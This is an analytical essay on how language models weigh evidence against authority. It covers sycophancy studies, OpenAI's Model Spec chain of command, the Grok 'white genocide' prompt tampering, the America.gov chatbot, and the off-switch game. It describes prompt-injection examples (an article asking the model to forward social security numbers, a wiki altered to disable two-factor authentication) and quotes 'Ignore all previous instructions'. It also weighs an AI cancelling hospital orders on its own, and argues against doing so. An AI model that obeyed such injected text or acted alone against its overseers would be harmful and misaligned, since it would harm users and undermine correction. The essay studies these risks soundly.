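Models can also react more strongly to disagreement than to agreement from the same source. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it another language model's answer and how often that model was right. The other model was made up, so the researchers could vary its answer and set its accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

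On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time should have no effect. But when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually changed its answer unless its confidence was above about 0.77. With an adviser who was right 70 percent of the time, that threshold rose to 0.96, whereas under Bayes' rule it should be 0.70. In the museum example, Gemma would probably have switched to Tuesdays.

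Overall, when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. Gemma changed its mind much less often when it could see that answer, because models tend to stick to what they have already said. The two biases partly cancelled out, but a model with both is still unreliable, because its final answer depends on whether it can see its first one. The adviser was another AI, so trying to please users can't fully explain the overreaction to opposing advice.

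### Why training for firmness makes a model stubborn

Training models to stand by right answers when users object can teach them never to change their answers, if the user is wrong in every training example. Following that rule would earn a perfect score in training, and it is easier to learn than how to judge an argument.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn, and scored each reply by how many right answers it led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They trained some models only on examples of resisting bad arguments, some only on examples of accepting good ones, and others on an equal mixture. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

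| Training | Kept a right answer against a bad argument | Accepted a good correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% |
| Only resisting | 51% | 14% |
| Only accepting | 42% | 66% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% |

Training only for resistance made this model reject most good corrections and did not make it better at keeping right answers. The results varied a lot between runs, and in some the model refused to answer questions at all. The same training did improve resistance in two smaller models, but they also became much worse at accepting corrections.

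Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined a smaller model with balanced training and could predict with about 96 percent accuracy whether it would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Comparing those probabilities is a sensible rule for trivia, but a model that used only this rule would ignore who is speaking, and would reject a surprising truth from an expert as readily as from a stranger.

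More recent studies have found the same trade-off. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in 33 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. On questions about people and creative works, the same training improved both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training for both goals at once helped, but none of the four models improved on both in every set of questions.

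A low sycophancy score can be misleading, because the model may also be rejecting good evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions were correct. The researchers also took two small models and set to zero 1,000 weights in each that supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer good corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, although their general abilities barely changed. Sycophancy and accepting good corrections evidently depend on some of the same weights.

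Developers can at least include training examples in which the user is right. For each trivia question, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used one example with a mistaken user and one with a correct user, to stop the model from learning to disagree with everyone. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all 13 versions of their questions. The share of right answers it kept against false assertions rose from 18 to 67 percent, but the share of true corrections it accepted fell from 92 to 65 percent. Its judgment still improved, because it had been only 10 points more likely to give up a wrong answer for a true assertion than a right answer for a false one, and after training it was 32 points more likely. But the drop in accepted corrections would matter a great deal if its users were mostly experts.

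### Whether deference to developers is sycophancy

By the same definition, a model is sycophantic towards its developers if it agrees with a view because they hold it or want the model to hold it. The cause could also be the same. Developers decide how to grade a model's answers, and if their graders preferred answers that praised the company's products, training would reward the model for believing, or at least asserting, that the products are good. Deferring to developers would be sycophantic only if the model deferred more than their reliability warrants.

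None of these experiments measured deference to developers, but researchers could adapt several of them to do so. They could present a model with the same claim, either from its developer or from another company, and state that both companies are right about such things 70 percent of the time. A model with a credence of 0.8 in the opposite claim should lower that credence to 0.63 whichever company makes the claim. If the model lowered it to 0.63 for the other company but to 0.4 for its developer, the difference would be due to who made the claim. As with trained-in beliefs, the researchers could then mention the developer's commercial interest and see whether the model's credence in the developer's claim fell.

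The audience experiment is harder to adapt, because a model can reasonably assume that its developers may read anything it writes. Outside researchers could run a downloadable model on their own computers and truthfully tell it that its developers won't see the answers, though it might not believe them. If the model agreed with its developers less in private, that would be strong evidence of flattery. If it agreed just as much, it might be weighing their word properly, or it might have learned a habit of agreeing. The researchers would need the comparison with another company to tell which.

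All these tests work best for claims in a prompt, because researchers can remove the claim and see what the model believes without it. They can't do this for a belief that developers have trained in. The closest substitute is to ask an earlier version of the model, from before that training, about the same product. If the later version rates the product more highly, the researchers should check whether the developers added new evidence, such as a successful trial, or only praise.

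## Does a developer's authority over what an AI does extend to what it believes?

A company can tell its AI to praise a product, keep quiet about it or stop selling it, but these orders don't change how good the product is. Suppose the company in the drug example writes in its system prompt, "Never tell patients that this drug harms the kidneys." This gives the AI a reason to keep quiet, but no evidence about whether the drug harms the kidneys. If the AI was 95 percent sure that it does, it should still be about that sure.

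### Believing, asserting and acting

People usually say what they believe when asked and act on it, but they don't have to. A doctor who believes that a patient is dying may wait for the family to arrive before saying so.

A good reason to say something may not be a reason to believe it. The philosopher William Alston asked whether you could believe, for 500 million dollars, that the United States is still a British colony. You would have an excellent reason to say so and to act as if it were true. But the money isn't evidence about who governs the United States, and most people couldn't believe the claim however hard they tried. Likewise, an order can give an AI a reason to speak, act or keep quiet without making anything more likely to be true.

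Unlike Alston's rich stranger, a developer can retrain the AI until it believes the claim. But causing the AI to believe the claim doesn't give it any reason to think the claim is true.

Joseph Raz, whose argument for deferring to authorities Zagzebski applied to belief, was mainly interested in authority over action. One of his examples is an arbitrator. If two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle where a fence should go, both should follow the ruling, even if one of them thinks the arbitrator misread the map. The ruling replaces their own reasons about where to put the fence, but the loser doesn't have to believe that the map supports it. Part of the reason to obey is that the dispute has to end, which isn't evidence about what the map shows.

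Much of a developer's authority covers matters that somebody has to decide, such as whether a chatbot discusses politics, which language it answers in and how much money it may spend. In these cases there is often no fact for the developer to get wrong. But whether a drug damages kidneys is a question of fact, so a developer's word on it counts only as far as the developer is likely to know the answer.

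In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. Believing a claim, in his account, means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. For example, a lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial while privately believing the client is guilty.

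*Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (Michael Bratman, 1992) distinguishes belief from acceptance. Belief aims at truth and stays the same from one situation to the next, and people can't simply choose it. They can choose to accept a claim for practical reasons, and can accept it in one situation but not in another. Bratman imagines having a chair and a tall ladder that he thinks are equally likely to be sound. He takes for granted that the chair is sound and sits down, but he doesn't take this for granted about the ladder, because a fall from it would be much worse.

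Developers can reasonably ask an AI to accept many things that it doesn't believe. A bank might tell its chatbot to treat every caller as a possible fraudster until the caller passes a security check. The chatbot can believe that nearly all callers are honest and still insist on the check. But it would be a mistake for the chatbot to then write "suspected fraudster" in a customer's file, because the bank meant that premise to apply only to the security check.

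Language models can do something like accepting a premise without believing it. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to pretend stopped pretending once the instruction was removed, and acceptance should end the same way. But an AI that keeps notes has to be careful, because it may later read a premise it had only accepted and mistake it for a fact.

### What an order can reveal

An order can still be indirect evidence, because it reveals something about whoever gave it. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot never to discuss battery recalls. The chatbot starts with a credence of 0.01 that the manufacturer has recalled the batteries in the phones it sells. If the shop would write this instruction with probability 0.5 after a recall and 0.02 otherwise, the chatbot's new credence should be:

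0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

The shop's instruction not to mention a recall has made the chatbot twenty times as confident that there was one. It can follow the instruction and still believe this. If a customer asks whether it is safe to charge the phone overnight, the chatbot may have to decide whether the danger outweighs the shop's wishes, but it shouldn't make that decision easier by persuading itself that there was no recall.

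The order in the drug example works the same way. A company might forbid its AI to mention kidney damage because lawyers advised it to, because a competitor spread a false rumour, or because the damage is real. The order could raise or lower the AI's credence that the drug damages the kidneys, but only as far as the relative likelihood of those explanations warrants.

### OpenAI's chain of command

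OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by where they come from. The Spec uses "developer" for a customer who builds a product with OpenAI's models, but "operator" is clearer here, since OpenAI is the one that develops the models. From highest to lowest, the October 2025 version has these levels:

1. *Root*: rules in the Spec that no message can override, most of them prohibitions, such as those against helping to build weapons of mass destruction.
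2. *System*: other rules that OpenAI sets, either in the Spec or in a message to the model.
3. *Developer*: an operator's instructions.
4. *User*: requests from the person using the product.
5. *Guideline*: defaults that the context can change. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.
6. *No authority*: text that a tool returns, text that someone quotes, and the model's own earlier messages.

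A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

OpenAI's place at the top of this ranking gives it a great deal of power. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version had moved every rule inside the chain of command, so whoever was at the highest level could change the rules at every other level. In the October version, no message, even from OpenAI, can override a root rule, but the company can still rewrite the document and train the next model on it.

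The bottom of the ranking matters most for an AI that searches the web. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary. The article ends with a line asking the reader to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should summarise the tips and mention the odd request, but not carry it out. In another example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page and added steps to switch off two-factor authentication. Although the user has given the page some authority, the model should still ask before weakening anyone's security.

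In the productivity example, the model uses the information in the article but does not follow any instructions in it. This is the right distinction, and it means that the best evidence in a conversation may come from a source with no authority over what the model does. The table applies this distinction to the question of whether a drug harms the kidneys.

| Source | Authority to give the model instructions | Value as evidence about the drug |
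|---|---|---|
| A message from OpenAI | Above operators and users | Small, unless OpenAI has looked into the drug |
| A pharmacy's system prompt | Above users | Moderate, but less if the pharmacy profits from the drug |
| A user | Below the pharmacy | Small for most users, large for a kidney specialist |
| A report of a large, well-run trial, found by search | None | Large |

A model could confuse a source's authority to give instructions with its reliability about facts. OpenAI trains its models to put system instructions first, then those of operators, users and tools, and it describes the higher-priority instructions as "more trusted". Training that rewards a model for obeying a source might also teach it to believe that source, even on subjects such as medicine, where the source may not be reliable. There is some evidence for this, since the models that Du and colleagues tested were unusually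 easy to persuade with commands. But the models that Slocum and colleagues tested gave search results more weight than system prompts, which is the reverse of the order of authority.

### Withholding the truth without losing it

OpenAI's rules on truthfulness cover both what the model says and what it tries to achieve by saying it. The Model Spec has a rule headed "Do not lie", and it lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm. Under the principle "Seek the truth together", OpenAI wants its models to help people make their own decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda.

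This applies to OpenAI's own interests too. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading. The model should point out that the free plan may be enough, and pushing the paid plan breaks the rules. But a model that believed every user needed the paid plan could push it sincerely, so the rule works only if OpenAI's training hasn't distorted the model's beliefs about the product.

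In other examples, a model may hold something back. An operator can set up an algebra tutor that gives hints but never the full solution. If a student types "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands the answer, the tutor should keep giving hints. It still has to know how to solve the problem to give useful hints. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model may hedge about as far as honesty allows and answer that some people believe in her and some don't, because the user could be a child or a parent with a child listening.

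The Spec also contains a good example of acceptance. OpenAI tells its models to act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. A model can follow this rule while being 95 percent sure that it is in a test. Gemini 3 treated a real newsletter as fiction, and a model that did the same with a real company's database could do serious damage. The rule prevents that without changing what the model believes about its situation.

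### What the ranking leaves open

A chain of command determines which of two conflicting instructions an AI should follow, but not which of two conflicting factual claims is true. Suppose a pharmacy's system prompt gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller as 4 grams, and the model finds a notice from the regulator lowering it to 3. The pharmacy has more authority than a web page to instruct the model, but that authority has no bearing on whether the maximum dose is 4 grams.

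If the pharmacy had written "Tell customers that the maximum is 4 grams", the model would have an instruction based on a false belief. OpenAI tells models to set aside instructions they suspect are mistaken. This helps, but the ranking doesn't determine how strong the suspicion has to be, or whether a single web page is enough to justify it.

OpenAI also has a rule that a model shouldn't let lower-ranked text influence how it interprets higher-ranked principles. This protects the model from a page arguing that the rules, properly understood, require it to hand over a password. The regulator's notice shows that a fact behind the pharmacy's instruction has changed, without reinterpreting the instruction. A sensible model would believe the notice, avoid telling anyone that 4 grams is safe, and either ask the pharmacy or send the customer to a pharmacist.

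OpenAI has since worked on part of this problem. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### Grok and South Africa

Operators sometimes use their authority over a chatbot to influence what it says about contested questions of fact. On 14 May 2025 Grok, which answers people who tag it on the social network X, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's earnings. It sometimes wrote that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real, though other replies called the claim disputed.

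xAI, which makes Grok, explained the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its own policies. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor the chatbot around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible.

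Whoever changed the prompt could make Grok talk about South Africa, but gave it no evidence about the country. A South African court had dismissed the idea of a white genocide as imaginary just that February. Grok's replies were also inconsistent, as one might expect from a model told to accept a claim it didn't believe. If xAI had instead trained the belief into Grok with thousands of documents, Grok would probably have expressed it more consistently, and users might never have noticed.

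Elon Musk has also changed Grok openly, announcing several adjustments after it gave answers he disagreed with, according to the Daily Beast. When Grok answered that right-wing violence had become more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, Musk called this "objectively false" and complained that Grok was repeating the traditional media. Musk might have had evidence for this factual claim, and if so, Grok should have weighed that evidence as it would anyone else's. Owning the company gives Musk the right to decide what Grok talks about, but it doesn't make him better at judging how frequent or deadly political violence is.

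### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that helps people find government information and services. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and within hours its answers were contradicting him.

Daniel Dale, who checks facts for CNN, tried the chatbot on a range of Trump's claims, and Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) lists several of the answers he reported. The chatbot gave the certified result of the 2020 election, which Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232. It said that grocery prices hadn't fallen since January 2025, that official data didn't support Trump's figure of $21 trillion in investment, and that South Korea had kept paying its share of the cost of US troops under Biden. It also said that Trump hadn't inherited the worst inflation in history, since the 12-month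 rate was 3 percent when he took office.

Reporters from the Associated Press got similar results. The chatbot answered that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions (Weissert 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). But the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked about the 2020 election again, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

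The next day Dale wrote that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot so that it no longer corrected Trump. It had stopped answering Dale's questions about the election, inflation and many other topics. Other people's results were less consistent. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot was still rejecting the "worst inflation" claim that day, citing the official price index. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that in the morning the chatbot refused to answer questions about the election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from the launch.

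The White House didn't explain any of this, but it said it would keep updating the site to provide the most accurate information. According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), an official also told Dale that the president and his administration "have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election". That remark makes deliberate interference more likely, but it isn't an admission. Fortune blamed the White House for the refusals in its headline on the Associated Press story, but the story reported only that the answers had changed.

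There are innocent explanations too. David Nesting, a former government technology official, told Lotz that questions about the election may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so chance determines each response. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance might be responsible, but thought the chatbot's restrictions could also be pushing its answers towards what the president or his party wants. The refusals shared a phrase about not providing "political commentary", which suggests that someone had written an instruction against it, though that instruction may have been there since the launch. Journalists asked the General Services Administration about the chatbot's restrictions, but it did not immediately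 reply.

None of this is evidence that the models' beliefs about the election had changed. A model can refuse to answer regardless of what it believes, and the two companies probably hadn't retrained their models overnight. Someone could test what the models believe by asking a question whose answer depends on who won but that doesn't mention the vote, such as who took the oath of office in January 2021.

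If the administration did order the refusals, it was using an authority that operators normally have. A government can decide that its benefits website won't discuss elections, just as the maker of a recipe app can decide that the app won't discuss sport. It is harder to defend the refusal to answer Lotz's question about what official documents record of the attack on the Capitol, because the site exists to provide official information. An order to answer that Trump won would have gone much further, because people would have left with a false belief that the government appeared to endorse.

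The conflict here was also between two parts of one government. As Dale pointed out, the accurate answers relied on official federal information. The president has authority over the website, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects the price data. An AI deferring to the government about inflation should have believed the bureau.

OpenAI gives operators broad freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too heavily to lose business to competitors. That argument is reasonable for recipe apps and shops, but it would be weak for a government website, which has no direct competitor and whose answers people may take as official.

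### Why acting needs more confidence than believing

An AI that keeps quiet can usually speak up later, but it often can't easily undo an action. Suppose an AI orders medicines for a hospital. Its developer has told it to keep buying a certain drug, and the AI is 90 percent confident that the developer is wrong about the drug's safety. Cancelling the orders itself would gain 1 unit of benefit if the AI is right, because some patients would avoid kidney damage, and lose 20 if it is wrong, because patients would go without a drug that keeps them alive. Cancelling therefore loses 1.1 units on average, while reporting its evidence and letting people decide gains 0.7.

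- Acting alone: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1
- Reporting: 0.7
- Doing nothing: 0

The AI should therefore report, even though it is very probably right. Unless it is more than 95 percent confident, acting alone is worse than doing nothing. The AI doesn't need to change its belief to suit this decision, and it can tell the hospital that it thinks there is a 90 percent chance the developer is wrong.

Some philosophers would object to separating belief from action so neatly, because they think the stakes affect what a person knows. In Jason Stanley's version of a well-known example, a woman remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays. If little depends on it, she knows the bank will be open this Saturday. If she has to deposit a cheque before a large bill falls due, the same memory isn't enough for her to know. That may be how people use the word "know", but a larger bill doesn't make the bank more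 likely to be closed, so her credence can stay the same.

### The off-switch game

The value of reporting comes from what the people who receive the report can add. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell worked out when an AI should let a person stop it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action that is worth *u* to a person, but the robot doesn't know *u*. It has three choices:

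- It can act at once, which is worth E[u], the average value of *u* given what the robot believes.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

If the person knows *u* and decides rationally, they will let the robot continue only when *u* is above 0. Waiting is then worth E[max(u, 0)], the average with every loss replaced by 0. This is never less than E[u] or 0, so the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does better if it is unsure whether *u* is above or below 0. In the hospital example, a reviewer who always knew the truth would make waiting worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

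An AI's own reason to leave its off switch alone depends on its being uncertain whether its action is good. If it is certain the action is good, it sees nothing to gain by waiting for a person's approval. A person who never makes mistakes would approve the action anyway, and a person who sometimes makes mistakes might block it. This holds even if the AI is wrong about the action.

Reviewers do make mistakes, and the hospital example already allows for this. Suppose a reviewer reaches the right decision with probability *q*, whether the AI is right or wrong. Reporting is then worth:

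0.9 × q − 0.1 × 20 × (1 − q) = 2.9q − 2

This equals 0.7 when the reviewer is right about 93 percent of the time. With the same reviewer, acting alone would be the better choice only if the AI were more than 99.6 percent confident. The threshold is so high because wrong cancellations are so harmful and the reviewer prevents most of them.

A developer that sells the drug might reject every report, true or false. Reporting would then be worth 0, the same as doing nothing, which is still better than the −1.1 from acting alone. A reviewer who approved every report without reading it would be worse, because the result would be the same as if the AI acted alone.

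These sums use the AI's own confidence, so they go wrong if that confidence is too high. Suppose an AI is 99.8 percent confident but is right only 90 percent of the time when it feels that sure. It will calculate that it should act alone, expecting to gain 0.96, but will lose 1.1 on average. Overconfidence on this scale is plausible, since GPT-4o's confidence far exceeded its accuracy in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Newer models may be better calibrated, but an AI that has to be 99.6 percent sure before acting alone needs evidence that it can tell a 99.6 percent chance of being right from a 95 percent chance.

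### Orders as evidence of what people want

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell compared a robot that obeys orders with one that uses them to infer what a person wants. In their model, a person gives the robot a series of orders, usually choosing what is best for themselves but sometimes making a mistake. The obedient robot carries out each order exactly. The other robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever best satisfies them.

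For example, suppose someone asks for sugar in their coffee on nineteen mornings and salt on the twentieth. The obedient robot adds salt. The other robot concludes that the person probably misspoke, and adds sugar.

A robot can do better than an obedient one only if the person giving it orders sometimes makes mistakes. In that case, a robot that infers the person's preferences can do better, but it has to disobey sometimes. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a small child switch it to manual driving by accident.

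The result depends on the robot having a good model of the person. When Milli and colleagues left something the person cared about out of the robot's model, the robot explained the person's orders by the factors it did know about, got the person's preferences wrong, and could do worse than an obedient robot. Suppose a hospital always orders the more expensive of two dialysis machines. An AI that knows only about price and performance may conclude that the hospital keeps making a mistake, and order the cheaper one. If the nurses are trained only on the expensive machine, the AI's reason for disobeying was wrong, even though it looked sound given what the AI knew. Adding irrelevant factors to the robot's model did less harm, because it tended to make the robot more obedient.

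Milli and colleagues also suggested a way for a robot to detect that its model is bad. A robot with an adequate model should obey the first order it receives, because it should be able to find some set of preferences that makes the order sensible. If it would disobey that first order, its model is probably missing something. They concluded that robots might intelligently decide when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience.

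If the first instructions in a system prompt seem irrational, the AI should suspect that it has misunderstood the business before it suspects that the developer is foolish. This presumption is less useful when the disagreement is about facts. The AI might understand exactly why a company wants to sell a drug and still have better evidence than the company about whether the drug is safe. The company's order to sell it would be good evidence of what the company wants, but poor evidence about the drug's safety.

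### What an AI gives up by not acting

Under a rule against acting alone, patients in the hospital example suffer preventable harm whenever the AI is right, as it is nine times out of ten, and the developer ignores its report. The loss grows with the benefit at stake. If a correct cancellation gained 10 instead of 1, acting alone would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, far better than making a report that nobody reads, but a strict rule would still forbid it.

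OpenAI accepts that drawback. Its models must stay within the scope agreed with the user or operator, even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would help, they should tell the user and ask. They may not enforce law or morality, which rules out whistleblowing. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

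The best defence of this is that the AI's estimate of the benefit comes from the same reasoning as its belief, and may be just as wrong. An AI that acted alone whenever enough was at stake would also be easy to manipulate. Anyone who wanted it to break a rule would only have to convince it that thousands of people would die otherwise, an argument OpenAI warns its models about. Many copies of a model may also make the same mistake. If 1,000 hospitals used an AI that had misread one trial, all of them might cancel the drug in the same week, whereas 1,000 pharmacists would be unlikely to all misread it in the same way.

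Another reply is that the AI can achieve most of the benefit without acting alone. Developers can make its reports quicker to read and harder to ignore, and can authorise small, reversible steps in advance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. A hospital could likewise authorise its AI to delay an order for a day while a pharmacist reads the report, which would let the AI act on its evidence without exceeding its authority. If the AI is right 90% of the time, and the delay gains 0.1 when it is right and loses 0.2 when it is wrong, the delay adds an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07 to the value of the report.

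This reply is weakest when the developer is the problem. A company that knows its drug is dangerous won't authorise a delay and can easily ignore reports. OpenAI monitors how people use its models and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm. This monitoring can catch a dangerous customer, but it is less likely to catch a mistake or a lie by OpenAI. A developer could reduce this risk by letting its AI also send reports to an outside auditor. This would work only if the auditor read the reports and the developer set up the arrangement before it had something to hide.
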